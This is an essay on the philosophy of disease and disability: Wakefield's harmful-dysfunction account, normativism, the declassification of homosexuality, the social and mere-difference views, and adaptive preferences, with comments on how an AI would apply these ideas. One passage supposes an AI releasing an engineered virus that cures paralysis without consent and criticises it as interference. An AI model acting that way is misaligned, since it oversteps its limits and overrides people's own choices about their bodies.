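Critics have written much more about Wakefield's idea of dysfunction than about his idea of harm. In *On Harm* (2021), the philosopher Rachel Cooper points out that Wakefield himself has said comparatively little about harm. Her chapter appeared in *Defining Mental Disorder*, which includes Wakefield's reply to each critic. According to a review by Fagerberg (2023), Cooper objects to counting whatever a society disvalues as harm, while De Block and Sholl argue that harm and dysfunction are harder to separate than Wakefield claims.

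The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical skin condition that leads people in some cultures to worship whoever has it as a god. By Wakefield's cultural standard, the same rash could be a disorder in one culture but not in another where people worship those who have it. This has some plausibility, since the worshipped person may really be better off. But a rash that itched all night would be bad for him however much his neighbours admired it, because their opinion isn't the only thing that affects his welfare.

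A cultural standard is particularly hard for an AI to apply if it works in every country. If the AI follows the local standard in each place, it will treat people for conditions their neighbours dislike, but using one country's standard everywhere will impose that country's tastes on everyone else. Most people also belong to more than one culture. A young woman who has left a strict religious community may still live near its members, and her parents and friends may disagree about whether her lack of interest in marriage harms her.

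Boorse wants Wakefield to delete all his remarks about social values. In *Wakefield on harm, health, and homosexuality* (2024), he argues that these remarks are either trivial or depend on false views about disease or ethics, or on an unacceptable medical ethics. An AI could ask the person concerned whether a condition is harmful, rather than rely on social values. That usually works, but a man in a manic episode may feel wonderful while he gives away his savings. An AI could also judge harm by a theory of what makes a life go well, regardless of anyone's opinion of that life, but it would need the right theory, and philosophers disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about disease.

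Ereshefsky instead complains that the two requirements end discussion too early. Wakefield treats every condition that fails either one as healthy, but a definition seems a poor reason to stop asking whether a doctor should help a woman who cannot have an orgasm.

### Defining disease by values

If we need a value judgment anyway, perhaps we can do without dysfunction, as many normativists hold. In a 2002 paper, Cooper analysed a disease as a bad thing to have that we judge to need medical attention. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt starts from health, which he defines as the ability to reach one's vital goals, roughly those a person must achieve to be at least minimally happy. The child who cannot learn to read, a problem for Wakefield, is an easy case for Nordenfelt because he can point to what the child will be unable to do.

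The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Glackin (2019) the most philosophically sophisticated recent version of this view. Glackin separates two questions about any disease. For type 1 diabetes, the first is what is physically going on, and biologists can answer that the pancreas makes too little insulin. The second is why that physical state counts as a disease, which he thinks has an answer only because of our values. On his account, diabetes is real and researchers can study it like anything else in nature, but nothing in the pancreas makes it a disease unless we apply some standard.

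The main objection to normativism is that we think many people are badly off without thinking they are ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the poor, the ugly, people with no sense of humour and people who keep choosing disastrous partners. We also disapprove of thieves, usually without doubting their sanity. A normativist therefore has to explain what distinguishes the sick from these other people. Wakefield and Boorse answer that something inside the sick person has stopped working.

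Cooper's answer is that the sick need medical attention. But if medical attention just means treatment for diseases, the definition is circular. In 2007, John Harris tried to avoid this with an emergency-room test, under which a condition is a disorder if it makes someone worse off and emergency staff would be negligent not to remedy it if they could. Taken literally, the test would oblige staff to teach the local language to immigrants who are struggling without it.

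Ereshefsky adds that normativists can't explain some of our disagreements. Nearly everybody thinks alcoholism is bad for people, yet they still argue over whether it is a disease. If "disease" just meant "bad condition", the argument would make no sense.

Glackin denies that any of this is a problem. He says that to justify handling some conditions medically and others through the law or social policy, a normativist need only say that it is "morally speaking the right thing to do". This answer explains some cases fairly well, even though it sounds like a dodge. Suppose a company invented a pill that made poor people content with being poor. Most of us would object to giving them the pill instead of money, without first checking whether their brains were working properly. We would say that they had been wronged, or at least that they deserved better, and that the pill did not change that.

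The reply is much less useful as guidance for an AI. If a government tells an AI to treat diseases, the AI needs to know which conditions are diseases, and Glackin's answer is the ones it would be right to treat medically. The government wanted the word "disease" to settle that moral question, but on Glackin's view we have to settle it before we can use the word. He may well be right, in which case the instruction gives the AI much less guidance than the government thinks.

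### Homosexuality and the American manual

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first two editions of its diagnostic manual, published in 1952 and 1968. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker published evidence against the listing in 1957. She gave personality tests to gay and straight men who were not psychiatric patients. Experts who read the results without knowing the men's sexual orientation could not tell the two groups apart.

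From 1970, gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings. At the 1972 meeting, the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke as "Dr. Anonymous", wearing a mask and using a microphone that distorted his voice, because a psychiatrist who admitted to being gay could lose his job. Robert Spitzer, a member of the association's committee on diagnostic terms, met the activists and drafted a proposal. He argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or generally impair a person's social life, and that homosexuality often did neither. In December 1973, the board voted to remove homosexuality from the manual. Opponents demanded a ballot of the members, and 58% of those who voted in 1974 supported the board. The association kept a narrower diagnosis, under changing names, for people distressed by their own orientation until 1987.

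Normativists see the declassification of homosexuality as a change of values. They point out that activists won it mainly by moral argument, without any new discovery about homosexuality. Naturalists reply that it corrected a mistake, because once people studied homosexuality without prejudice, they found no malfunction.

Hooker's study offers both sides some support. It was real evidence, and psychiatrists ignored it for sixteen years. But its finding that gay men were as well adjusted as other men is evidence about harm, and doesn't show whether some mechanism of attraction was doing what natural selection had favoured it for. Naturalists disagree about this, as Boorse's concession about his own theory shows.

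Wakefield defends Spitzer's argument as coherent. Whether or not homosexuality involves a dysfunction, psychiatrists could judge it harmless in light of "evolving social values", and therefore not a disorder. Boorse answers that homosexuality harms some people enormously more than a tiny red dot does, and that neither Spitzer nor Wakefield can avoid the question of dysfunction. Much of that harm has come from other people's hostility. This is a problem for the cultural standard. In 1952, most Americans thought it was bad to be gay. If their opinion determined what counted as harm, treating gay men more cruelly would have strengthened the case for diagnosing them. Wakefield could exclude harms that people suffer only because others disapprove of them, but he would then be correcting society's standards instead of applying them.

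Before the American Civil War, the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. Soviet psychiatrists later diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". A naturalist can say that Cartwright was wrong about the facts, because no mechanism had failed in a person who fled slavery. Ereshefsky argues that a normativist can't say Cartwright was wrong, only that his values differed from ours. But that follows only if no values are better than others. A normativist who believes that slavery was evil even in Cartwright's time can say that he made a terrible moral mistake and that this made his diagnosis wrong, though she can't say that a better knowledge of anatomy would have corrected it.

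Suppose an AI had learned medicine from the psychiatric journals of 1960. If the naturalists are right, it could in principle have discovered that a condition was wrongly classed as a disorder by asking which mechanism had supposedly failed and testing whether it had. It would have had to distrust the journals' explanations of what had failed, which were stated confidently. If the normativists are right, no experiment would have been enough, and the AI would have had to take seriously the moral objections of the people psychiatrists were diagnosing, few of whom wrote in those journals.

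On either reading, an AI that deferred to expert opinion would have classed homosexuality as a disorder. Psychiatrists could correct their manual with a vote. But if the AI had also found a drug that changed sexual orientation, and doctors had given it to every gay teenager from 1960 onwards, there might have been few activists left by 1970 to challenge the diagnosis.

### What people count as a disease

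If experts can be so badly wrong, an AI might consult a wider range of people. *What is a disease?* (Tikkinen, Leinonen and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2010 postal survey in Finland of 3,000 members of the public, 1,500 doctors, 1,500 nurses and all 200 members of parliament, of whom 3,280 (53%) replied. They judged whether each of 60 "states of being", from breast cancer to wrinkles, was a disease and whether taxpayers should fund its treatment.

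At least 80% of every group agreed that 12 of the 60 were diseases, among them malaria, lung cancer, schizophrenia and autism. The same share agreed that five were not: ageing, grief, homosexuality, smoking and wrinkles. On ten others, at least a fifth of each group said yes and at least a fifth said no. These included menopause, lactose intolerance, drug addiction, malnutrition, infertility and needing glasses. Boorse counts the last two as diseases. Doctors were the most likely to call something a disease and the public the least likely, but doctors disagreed with one another as much as anyone else did. Some respondents accepted "motivational deficiency disorder" as a disease, although it is fictional, as Moynihan (2013) notes in *What is disease?*

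Across the 60 items, answers about disease and about public money correlated almost perfectly (0.96). Tikkinen and colleagues warn that placing the two questions next to each other on the form may have inflated the figure. Even so, it suggests that many people who call something a disease also mean that the public should help pay for it. An AI that read their answers as opinions about biology would misread some of them.

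Tikkinen, Rutanen and colleagues (2019), in *Public, health professional and legislator perspectives on the concept of psychiatric disease*, later analysed the same survey's responses on 20 states related to mental health and separated psychiatrists from other doctors. They gave each person a score from 20, for strongly denying that any of the states was a disease, to 100, for strongly agreeing that all of them were. The 70 psychiatrists averaged 73.5, other doctors 68.8, nurses 67.2, members of parliament 64.5 and the public 63.0. Psychiatrists and the public differed most over social anxiety disorder, which psychiatrists were 45.5 percentage points more likely to call a disease. The gap for gambling addiction was 38.1 points.

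Psychiatrists may know more about these conditions, be used to treating them, or see only the worst cases. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. But medical writing comes mostly from the professions most inclined to see conditions as diseases, so an AI that learned mainly from it would probably share that inclination.

Opinion also shifts over time. In a 1970s survey in Britain and Canada, 22% of secondary school pupils and 67% of general practitioners called depression a disease. In the Finnish survey, 75% of the public and 94% of doctors other than psychiatrists did. The countries and samples differ, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a change. Agreement among the public also does not show that people with the condition agree. The researchers did not ask respondents about their own psychiatric history, and most of the Finns who called autism a disease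 presumably were not autistic.

To find out what drives such answers, philosophers have begun running experiments that change one detail of a story at a time. *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire* (Varga, Latham and Stegenga, 2025) describes Sarah, a woman in her early thirties with a good job, a partner she loves and very little interest in sex. In one version, a genetic mutation causes this, Sarah is content and her society approves. In others, the cause is her upbringing, or she wishes she were different, or her society thinks her desire is bad for her. Some participants read about a man called Martin instead, and some read about a character with unusually strong desire. Varying these five details produced 32 versions, and 392 Americans took part.

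People were influenced by whether the cause was biological or social when deciding if the condition was a disorder. Their view of whether it was a proper target for medical treatment depended on whether Sarah or Martin minded it. Both judgments also varied with whether people thought something was malfunctioning. The character's sex, the direction of the desire and society's opinion had no significant overall effect. The participants seem to have treated "Is it a disorder?" and "Should a doctor treat it?" as different questions, as Boorse recommends. They also seem to have cared more about the character's own view than about society's, which is a problem for Wakefield's account if he means it to describe how ordinary people think. But with only about 12 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed effects that depend on a combination of details, such as a double standard that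 applies only to women with strong desire.

Other experiments suggest that values also affect whether people consider a condition a disorder. In two experiments described in *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease*, people's judgments about disease depended on both how common a condition was and how good or bad it was. Its frequency no longer made a difference once the researchers controlled for participants' judgments of its normality. These results contrast with Edouard Machery's tentative 2023 finding that ordinary people's concept of disease is naturalistic, meaning that it doesn't depend on value judgments. Earlier work had shown that when people judge what is normal, they mix what is common with what is good. So someone who calls a condition normal may partly be expressing approval, even if she sincerely believes she is stating a fact, and an AI that learns the word "normal"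 from her will learn the same mixture.

Varga and Latham have found that most laypeople and medical students, like the World Health Organization, think of health as more than the absence of disease. In *Health and Disease*, Varga, Latham and Machery (2026) describe growing interest in combining such experiments with philosophical argument. The argument is still needed because a common way of using a word can be a bad one. Varga and colleagues say that if their participants had judged men and women by a double standard, that would have been a reason to revise the ordinary concept.

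### Doing without the word

Hesslow thinks doctors rarely need to decide whether something is a disease, and he compares the question to an argument in a garage. A woman complains that her car is defective because it accelerates more slowly than her friend's car of the same model. The mechanic says that nothing is wrong with it and that the valves are just adjusted differently. They don't need to agree on whether the car is defective for her to ask him to make it faster.

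Ereshefsky proposes that in controversial cases we first describe the person's physical or psychological state without using words like "normal", "natural" or "dysfunction", and then say separately whether we value that state. For alcoholism, the description might cover how much a man drinks, what has happened to his liver and how he feels when he tries to stop. His wife and his doctor might agree on all of this and find that they actually disagree about whether to blame him.

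Ereshefsky admits that descriptions often contain hidden values, and claims only that his method makes values easier to see. This helps anyone checking an AI's work. If an AI reported only that a child has a disorder, her parents would have little to question. They could question each part of a report that she speaks 40 words, that most children her age speak several hundred, and that the AI considers this bad because she seems frustrated.

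The method still needs a way to decide which bad states are medical. Ereshefsky answers sociologically that they are the ones that fall within the expertise of health workers, and that another society might divide the work differently. This is sensible enough while doctors, teachers and social workers have different skills, but an AI that could do all their jobs would have no such division to go by. It could offer a miserable teenager a drug, a new school or help for her parents, and it couldn't choose among them by asking whose job it was.

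Some philosophers define health conditions by the role of institutions. In 2014 Quill Kukla proposed, roughly, that something is a health condition if it would be best for our collective well-being to have medical institutions deal with it. By 2022, according to the blog post *Kukla's Pragmatism about the Health Concept (Part 2/2)* (2024), Kukla had rejected conceptual analysis, the method Boorse and Wakefield use to search for the correct definition. The 2014 proposal avoids classing poverty as a health condition, because money usually helps poor people more than medicine does. But it depends on what is best for all of us, which may not be best for the person who has the condition. Soviet officials, for example, would readily have argued that locking up dissidents was good for collective well-being.

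We could also use different concepts of disease for different purposes. Lalumera describes how philosophers of medicine have begun to ask what the concept of disease should be, given our purposes, instead of what disease really is. Boorse similarly suggests that people can build on his basic concept to define treatable disease, disease that insurance should cover, or disease that removes criminal responsibility. Alcoholism might then count as a disease when a clinic decides whom to admit but not when a court sentences a drunk driver. This would stop a label that researchers chose for one purpose from having unintended effects. But the purposes can conflict, as they did when the World Health Organization tried to relabel old age, and somebody must then decide whose purposes come first.

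AI may make fixed diagnostic categories obsolete. In *The poverty of diagnostic essentialism*, Rohlfsen and Parsons (2025) argue that doctors have long assumed that each disease has an essence waiting to be discovered, and that AI is pushing them towards diagnoses built from changing patterns in data. An AI might replace a diagnosis of heart failure with a continually updated forecast of how the patient's heart, kidneys and breathing are likely to change, and recommend whatever improves the predicted outcome. For a patient who wants to breathe more easily, this could be much better than a label.

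Someone must still choose which outcomes the AI predicts and which of them count as bad. If it predicts days in hospital, it will favour treatments that keep people out of hospital, including some that leave them miserable at home. If it predicts school grades, a quiet daydreamer will look like a problem to solve. People will then disagree about which outcomes to choose instead of what counts as a disease. That disagreement may be easier to discuss, because people can see what they are arguing about, but only if the company that builds the system tells them which outcomes it chose.

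Dropping the word "disorder" also removes a protection. Cartwright had to claim that enslaved people who ran away were ill, and his critics could refute that. A slaveholder with pattern-finding software would not have needed to make the claim. He could have trained the software on his records of past escapes, and it might have accurately predicted that people whose children he had sold were likely to run. He could then have used it to look for a drug that lowered the risk. The forecast would have been correct and no one would have made a false diagnosis, so an AI could have seen what was wrong only by considering who wanted the escapes to stop.

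## Disability: a harm, a difference, or a mismatch with society?

Cartwright blamed a disease in enslaved people for a problem that slavery had created. In the 1970s, disabled people in Britain argued that doctors and officials were making a similar mistake about them. If they were right, an AI asked to deal with disability should put much of its effort into changing buildings, employers and laws, and less into changing people's bodies.

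### The social model

The 1975 definition of disability came from a British activist group called the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation. One of its founders, Paul Hunt, had lived for years in a residential institution, and its members wanted to live and work among everyone else. They agreed that they had impairments, but used "disability" to mean the disadvantage that society added. The sociologist Mike Oliver named this view the social model in the early 1980s.

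Some supporters of the social model also reject the idea of a normal body. Ron Amundson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that dividing human variation into normal and abnormal has "no firmer footing" than dividing people into races. The social model doesn't depend on this claim. Even if a wheelchair user's spine were damaged by any biological standard, the steps would still keep her out of the polling station.

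Taken literally, the definition leads to the odd result that an AI told to end disability could succeed without treating anyone, if it made every building, job and school suit every kind of body.

Critics, many of them disabled, object that some bad effects would remain even if society accommodated disabled people. A woman with severe rheumatoid arthritis could have a lift, short working hours and considerate colleagues, and still wake up in pain and be too tired to see her friends. She may want a better drug more than any change to her office. Supporters of the social definition can answer that pain and fatigue belong to the impairment, and that they never told doctors to ignore it. That answer is consistent, but it means that calling disability social doesn't settle whether to treat the impairment.

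Perfect accommodation may not be possible either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) mentions an argument that no society could suit every human variation equally well. For instance, some partially sighted people need bright light, which gives other people migraines. The activists of 1975 also wrote their definition for physical impairments. The same encyclopedia's *Disability* notes that this began a long neglect of intellectual and psychiatric disabilities, which activists and scholars have since tried to correct. Severe depression fits the social model badly, because it can make a person miserable even when everyone around them does all they can to help.

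### What the mere-difference view claims

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher with limited mobility, defends a more careful position in *The Minority Body* (2016). It concerns a society where everyone has good accommodations and there is no ableism, meaning prejudice and discrimination against disabled people. A bad-difference view holds that disability would tend to make people worse off even there, while a good-difference view holds that it would tend to make them better off. Barnes rejects both. Her mere-difference view, which she applies only to physical disability, implies that we can't say in general that disability would be likely to be good or bad for people in such a society, as Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo explain in their review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

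Barnes compares being disabled to being male or gay. She holds that disability by itself makes nobody's life better or worse, but that it can do either "depending on what it is combined with". For example, a weak hand might end a violinist's career but hardly matter to a singer. Barnes accepts that some bad effects have nothing to do with society, and says that she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society. She expects that some people would want to lose their disabilities even in a more just world, and sees nothing wrong with research that would help them. She even denies that pain is "neatly and directly correlated with reduction in well-being", although other philosophers sympathetic to her view make an exception for chronic pain.

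An AI that accepted all this could still repair the spine of anyone who asked, but it couldn't infer that a man's life was going badly just because he was paralysed.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Campbell and Stramondo admire the book, but they think that a disabled person would probably be somewhat worse off than a similar non-disabled person even without ableism. Becoming disabled is hard, some disabilities get worse with time, and a few, such as infantile Tay-Sachs disease, involve great suffering. Crawley (2022) argues in *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* that the best version of the bad-difference view claims only that disabled people are probably worse off than they would otherwise have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers on both sides could accept such a claim, as long as nobody took it to mean that disabled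 people are usually much worse off.

An AI would be wrong to turn this modest agreement into one score for each condition. The encyclopedia entry describes two life-saving operations with different side effects. The first always leaves the patient's limbs somewhat stiff. The second usually does no harm, but it leaves 2% of patients totally paralysed and in severe pain. If stiffness lowers a person's well-being by 2 points and the paralysis and pain lower it by 100, each operation reduces well-being by 2 points on average, but a patient might still strongly prefer one.

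The most common argument for a bad-difference view is that disability takes away options. Barnes replies that having more options doesn't reliably make people better off. Ebenezer Scrooge's money lets him do more than Bob Cratchit can, but we don't assume that Scrooge has the better life. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman add that most people have more ways of reaching the good things in life than they will ever need. Someone who loves sunsets and symphonies can go blind and still have plenty of beauty in her life. But she now has fewer alternatives, so losing her hearing too would be worse for her than if she could still see.

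Jeff McMahan argues that if each disability were neutral, having all of them together would be neutral too, which nobody can believe. But disabilities that are neutral individually could be harmful together if serious harm begins only when a person's reserves run out. Losing one kidney, for example, usually does little harm, but losing both is fatal without treatment.

Stoner suggests in *Ways to Be Worse Off* that people disagree partly because there are two ways to be worse off, one typified by hassles and the other by loneliness. Disability usually brings hassles but not loneliness. If so, the woman at the polling station can truthfully say both that the steps make her life harder and that her life is as good as her neighbour's.

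### Disability as whatever lowers well-being

In their 2009 welfarist account, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane define a disability as a stable physical or psychological trait that significantly lowers a person's well-being in their circumstances, not counting any harm from prejudice. Without that exception, dark skin would be a disability in a racist country.

The definition doesn't mention what is normal, so the conditions it counts as disabilities only partly overlap with Boorse's list of diseases. Most of the world's adults digest milk poorly. In a famine where the only relief food was powdered milk, this typical trait would be a disability. Colour-blindness is unusual, and Boorse would count it as a disease, but a colour-blind lawyer who hardly ever notices it has no disability. The same eyesight would be a disability if he badly wanted to become a pilot.

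Savulescu and Kahane agree with supporters of the social model that the harm of a disability depends on a person's surroundings as well as their body, but they deny that all of the harm comes from prejudice or injustice. An AI using their account would have no built-in reason to prefer surgery to ramps, and could compare them by how much each improved people's lives.

The exception for prejudice is hard to apply, though. The architect who put steps outside the polling station may have despised wheelchair users, never thought about them, or run out of money for a ramp. The voter has the same problem in each case, but how much of it counts towards a disability depends on what the architect was thinking.

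The account also makes disability bad by definition. A blind woman who says her disability isn't bad for her must be wrong, because a trait that isn't bad for her is not a disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore sets the definition aside in discussing whether disability harms people. Nearly everyone also has some lasting trait that makes life significantly worse, such as the quick temper that Amodei expects AI to fix. An AI told to remove every disability in this sense would have a reason to alter most people.

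### Is it wrong to cause a disability?

Several philosophers, including John Harris, Peter Singer and McMahan, have tried to refute the mere-difference view by asking what it would permit. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If disability is a mere difference, making someone disabled doesn't in itself make them worse off.
2. It is permissible to change someone in a way that doesn't in itself make them worse off.
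3. So if disability is a mere difference, it is permissible to make someone disabled.
4. It is not permissible to make someone disabled.
5. So disability is not a mere difference.

Barnes rejects the second premise. Suppose a man puts a drug in his colleague's coffee that permanently changes the colleague's sexual orientation. Being gay is no worse than being straight, but the man has done something terrible. He has interfered in the colleague's life without consent, and he has taken a serious risk, because the colleague may hate the result. He has also forced the colleague to rebuild a life that may include a marriage. Philosophers call the burdens of doing this "transition costs". Barnes thinks that considerations like these also explain why it would be wrong to blind the colleague.

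*Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter* (Ness and Barclay, 2023) explains why these transition costs can be so high. Sight affects how people work, travel, read and spend time with friends, so someone who goes blind loses a great deal at once, while any benefits come slowly. Newly blind people think mostly about what they have lost, and they need time to learn braille. The parts of the brain that handled vision also need time to take on other functions. Holly Tuke, who blogs about being blind, likes the fact that she never judges people by their appearance, but this is unlikely to console someone who has just lost her sight.

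Babies are a harder case for Barnes. They have no careers or habits to lose, and adults interfere in their lives all the time. In *Disability and mere difference* (2016), Kahane and Savulescu argued that her grounds fail to explain our conviction that causing disability is wrong. One of their examples is a pregnant woman who takes a drug that she knows will make her child deaf and blind. Another is a bystander who interferes with nobody, but could stop someone from unknowingly running a great risk of disability and doesn't. Kahane and Savulescu think we condemn both people because disability makes lives worse. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* also concludes that transition costs and interference don't explain the wrong in several cases.

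Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, answers that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not, so the bystander may well have a duty to step in. She also thinks her view leaves room to condemn the pregnant woman. She sees no reason to expect one explanation to cover every case, because they differ in consent, stigma and much else. Kahane and Savulescu also cite thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that damaged babies' limbs. Barnes objects that about 40% of the babies born with its effects died within a year, which is a tragedy on any view of disability.

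In the remaining cases, Barnes does allow people to bring about disability. She holds that only someone who already thinks disability is bad will find this unacceptable, so these cases give no independent support to the bad-difference view. Kahane and Savulescu reply that philosophers routinely reject theories for their unacceptable implications. If someone claims that morality is a myth, we can object that torturing babies is wrong, whether or not he agrees. They are right about the general method, but hardly anyone doubts that torturing babies is wrong, whereas many disabled people deny that their disabilities make them worse off. The people most confident that these disabled people are mistaken have usually never been disabled themselves, so the strength of their objection depends on how well they can judge lives very unlike their own.

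### Removing a disability unasked

Suppose an AI released a harmless engineered virus that repaired damaged spinal cords in a city where hundreds of people had used wheelchairs for decades. Many of them would be delighted, but the AI would have interfered with all of them without their consent, and some would lose a great deal. A professional wheelchair basketball player might lose her sport, her income and her place in the team. Ness and Barclay argue that transition costs can make it wrong to remove a disability as well as to cause one, and that people can face them even when they end up better off.

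Kahane and Savulescu claim that, on the mere-difference view, removing a disability must be as wrong as causing it. Barnes denies this, because someone who becomes disabled joins a group that faces prejudice, while someone who is cured joins "the comfortable majority". She can therefore say that paralysing the people of the city would have been much worse than curing them.

This reply is good enough for the world as it is, but it would fail in a society without ableism. Barnes would then need another difference between the two acts. She could point out that far more wheelchair users would want to walk than walkers would want to use a wheelchair, so the AI would have frustrated fewer people by curing wheelchair users than by disabling walkers. Kahane and Savulescu would presumably ask why so many people prefer to walk.

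An AI doesn't have to settle this for adults who can decide for themselves. People who think disability is bad can still hold that patients may refuse treatment, as the adult with the operable tumour may. Ness and Barclay add that people care about more than well-being. A man may stay committed to a friend or a career that no longer makes him happier, and such commitments can depend on a disability.

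The two camps can also agree about emergencies. If a surgeon finds that an unconscious cyclist has just injured her spine, he should try to save the use of her legs, because her life is built around walking and she would almost certainly want him to. If a man who has been paralysed for twenty years arrives unconscious with appendicitis, the surgeon should take out his appendix and leave his spine alone until the man can say what he wants.

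The choice of research targets is more divisive. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health considered dropping "reducing disability" from its mission statement and keeping only the goal of reducing illness. Supporters of the change argued that many disabled people value their disability as part of who they are and feel threatened by attempts to eliminate it. But it is hard to separate illness from disability, or research that improves life with a disability from research that aims to remove it.

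People with a condition often want treatment for some of its effects and not others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people with achondroplasia, a common form of dwarfism, would probably welcome a cure for the narrowing of the spine that can come with it, but many would probably turn down hormones to make them taller. Parents of children with Down's syndrome strongly support repairing heart valves and preventing Alzheimer's disease. They are ambivalent about treatments to improve cognition, and many oppose surgery to make their children's faces look more typical. An AI that considered each effect separately could do a great deal of good without deciding whether the world would be better without dwarfism or Down's syndrome.

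### What disabled people report

Most disabled people report a high quality of life, although non-disabled people tend to expect life with a serious disability to be grim. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called this the disability paradox in 1999. It may be partly because people who imagine being paralysed think about the paralysis, while people who have been paralysed for years spend most of the day thinking about other things. An AI that learned about paralysis from what non-disabled people write would probably overestimate how bad it is. The same error can affect disability weights, the numbers that health agencies use to compare conditions.

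Most of these studies don't show that disabled people are about as happy as everyone else, although disability scholars have often cited them for that claim. Hiller reviewed the research in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (2023) and found that disabled people have significantly lower well-being on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that the gap is much wider for certain disabilities and that ableism doesn't seem to account for all of it. He also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. In *How Disability Affects Well-Being* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA, he complains that philosophers on both sides had failed to consult the science properly.

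The gap also appears outside rich countries. Emerson and Llewellyn (2023) analysed UNICEF surveys of 296,693 women and 66,557 men in 27 low- and middle-income countries, and found that disabled people were less likely to say they were happy. With a sample this large, chance is an unlikely explanation. But they could be unhappier because they are in pain, poor or shunned by their neighbours, and an AI would need to know which before it could help.

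Studies that follow people after they become disabled come closer to showing the effects of disability, because they compare people with their earlier selves. Ness and Barclay cite a 2008 study by Oswald and Powdthavee, which found that people regain 30% to 50% of their lost mental well-being over time. If someone's score fell from 8 out of 10 to 6 after an accident, it would later rise to between 6.6 and 7.

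A much smaller study followed 17 people for four and a half years after a spinal cord injury. Five reported a consistently high quality of life, six struggled at first but then coped well, and two fluctuated. The other four reported a consistently low quality of life, often because of severe pain or because they were 35 or older when they were injured. Most of the 17 found the first seven months the hardest. Seventeen people are too few for reliable percentages, but their experiences show how much individual outcomes can differ from an average. For some of the four whose quality of life stayed low, an AI might do more good by relieving severe pain than by teaching them to walk.

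The effect of disability on well-being also depends on money. A 2005 study found that people who became disabled near retirement age lost more well-being if their wealth was below the median, although they later regained some of that well-being.

None of this shows how much of the lasting loss comes from the disability itself. Ness and Barclay point out that people who become disabled also encounter ableism for the first time, and that not everyone adjusts fully to such a large change. People disabled from birth never had to make that adjustment, so we may learn little about them from studies of accidents.

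Self-reports are good evidence of how people feel and whether they are satisfied with their lives, but weaker evidence about a life they haven't lived. A woman who has been blind from birth knows that she values her life, but she can't observe how it would have gone if she could see. Nor can a sighted woman observe how her life would have gone if she had been born blind. Ratings are also hard to compare, because a man who calls his life a 7 may be comparing it with the lives of other patients on his hospital ward rather than those of his old friends. Some disabled people may overstate their happiness because they expect others to discount it, or because they are tired of pity. Surveys also easily miss people who can't answer questions, including many with severe intellectual disabilities.

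Others can check much of what disabled people say about their lives. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed, wrote in 1990 that she needed her position changed every 20 minutes and couldn't swallow solid food. She also ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, made art with her mouth, and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. Someone who doubted her report of her feelings could still see that her life contained work, love and friendship.

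### Adaptive preferences

Some philosophers think disabled people's satisfaction is real but should count for less. They suspect that disabled people who say they wouldn't want a cure are like Aesop's fox, who finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fox to explain the general idea of adaptive preference. On a version that Barnes takes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, a preference is adaptive if it is for something worse and the person formed it because their options were limited.

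Barnes replies that limited options aren't enough to discredit a preference. Men can't become pregnant or give birth, but nobody treats their contentment as a way of coping with a limited life. To discredit disabled people's contentment, the critic also has to assume that being disabled is worse, which is the point in dispute. Barnes adds that refusing to believe people because they belong to a stigmatised group is itself an injustice.

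Campbell and Stramondo worry that the second reply also counts against Barnes. If critics may not assume that these preferences are adaptive, perhaps she may not assume that they aren't, and then nobody could use the testimony as evidence. Barnes had already suggested an answer in her reply to Kahane and Savulescu. People have often wrongly dismissed what marginalised groups say about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and this did great harm. Barnes doesn't claim that disabled people are infallible, but she thinks we need very good reasons to conclude that they are systematically mistaken.

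That is a sensible default, but some people do adjust to real deprivation. A woman who has been anaemic since childhood may say that she has plenty of energy, because she has never felt any different. After a few months of iron tablets, she may say that she had no idea how tired she had been. Her doctor had reason to doubt her first answer without assuming that anaemic people can't judge their own lives.

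### When an AI could doubt what people say

The better evidence for the doctor's doubt is that she tried the alternative and changed her mind. The blood test showed only that her blood was unusual, which would not have justified the doubt by itself. An AI could gather the better kind of evidence on a large scale by offering people treatments that wear off and seeing how many want to continue. Irreversible treatments are less informative because people adapt to those too. A man who gains his sight at 20 may be glad of it at 40, when his job and his marriage depend on it, but he might have been just as glad of his life if he had stayed blind.

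If people are content with a disability only because they can't get treatment, their contentment should fade once they can. An AI could test this by looking at what happens when a treatment becomes safe, free and easy to refuse. If most of the people who had said they were happy as they were took it and kept it, the AI would have some reason to give such statements less weight. The explanation would look much weaker if most still refused. The test is fair only where people can also live well without treatment. If a woman accepts surgery because her employer won't install a lift, her choice doesn't show that she was wrong about her disability.

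An AI might instead compare what people say with an objective measure of how their lives are going, but the measure can contain the assumption it is meant to test. Nussbaum once listed the use of all five senses among the capabilities that a flourishing life requires. By that standard, no blind person could flourish, however well their life was going. Around 2000, she reworded the list so that any combination of senses was enough.

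An AI should apply the same tests to everyone who says they are happy. People who emigrate or have children also adapt by changing their goals and the people they compare themselves with, and we usually believe them when they say they are happy. If an AI discounts a blind man's happiness because he has adapted, it should discount a parent's for the same reason.

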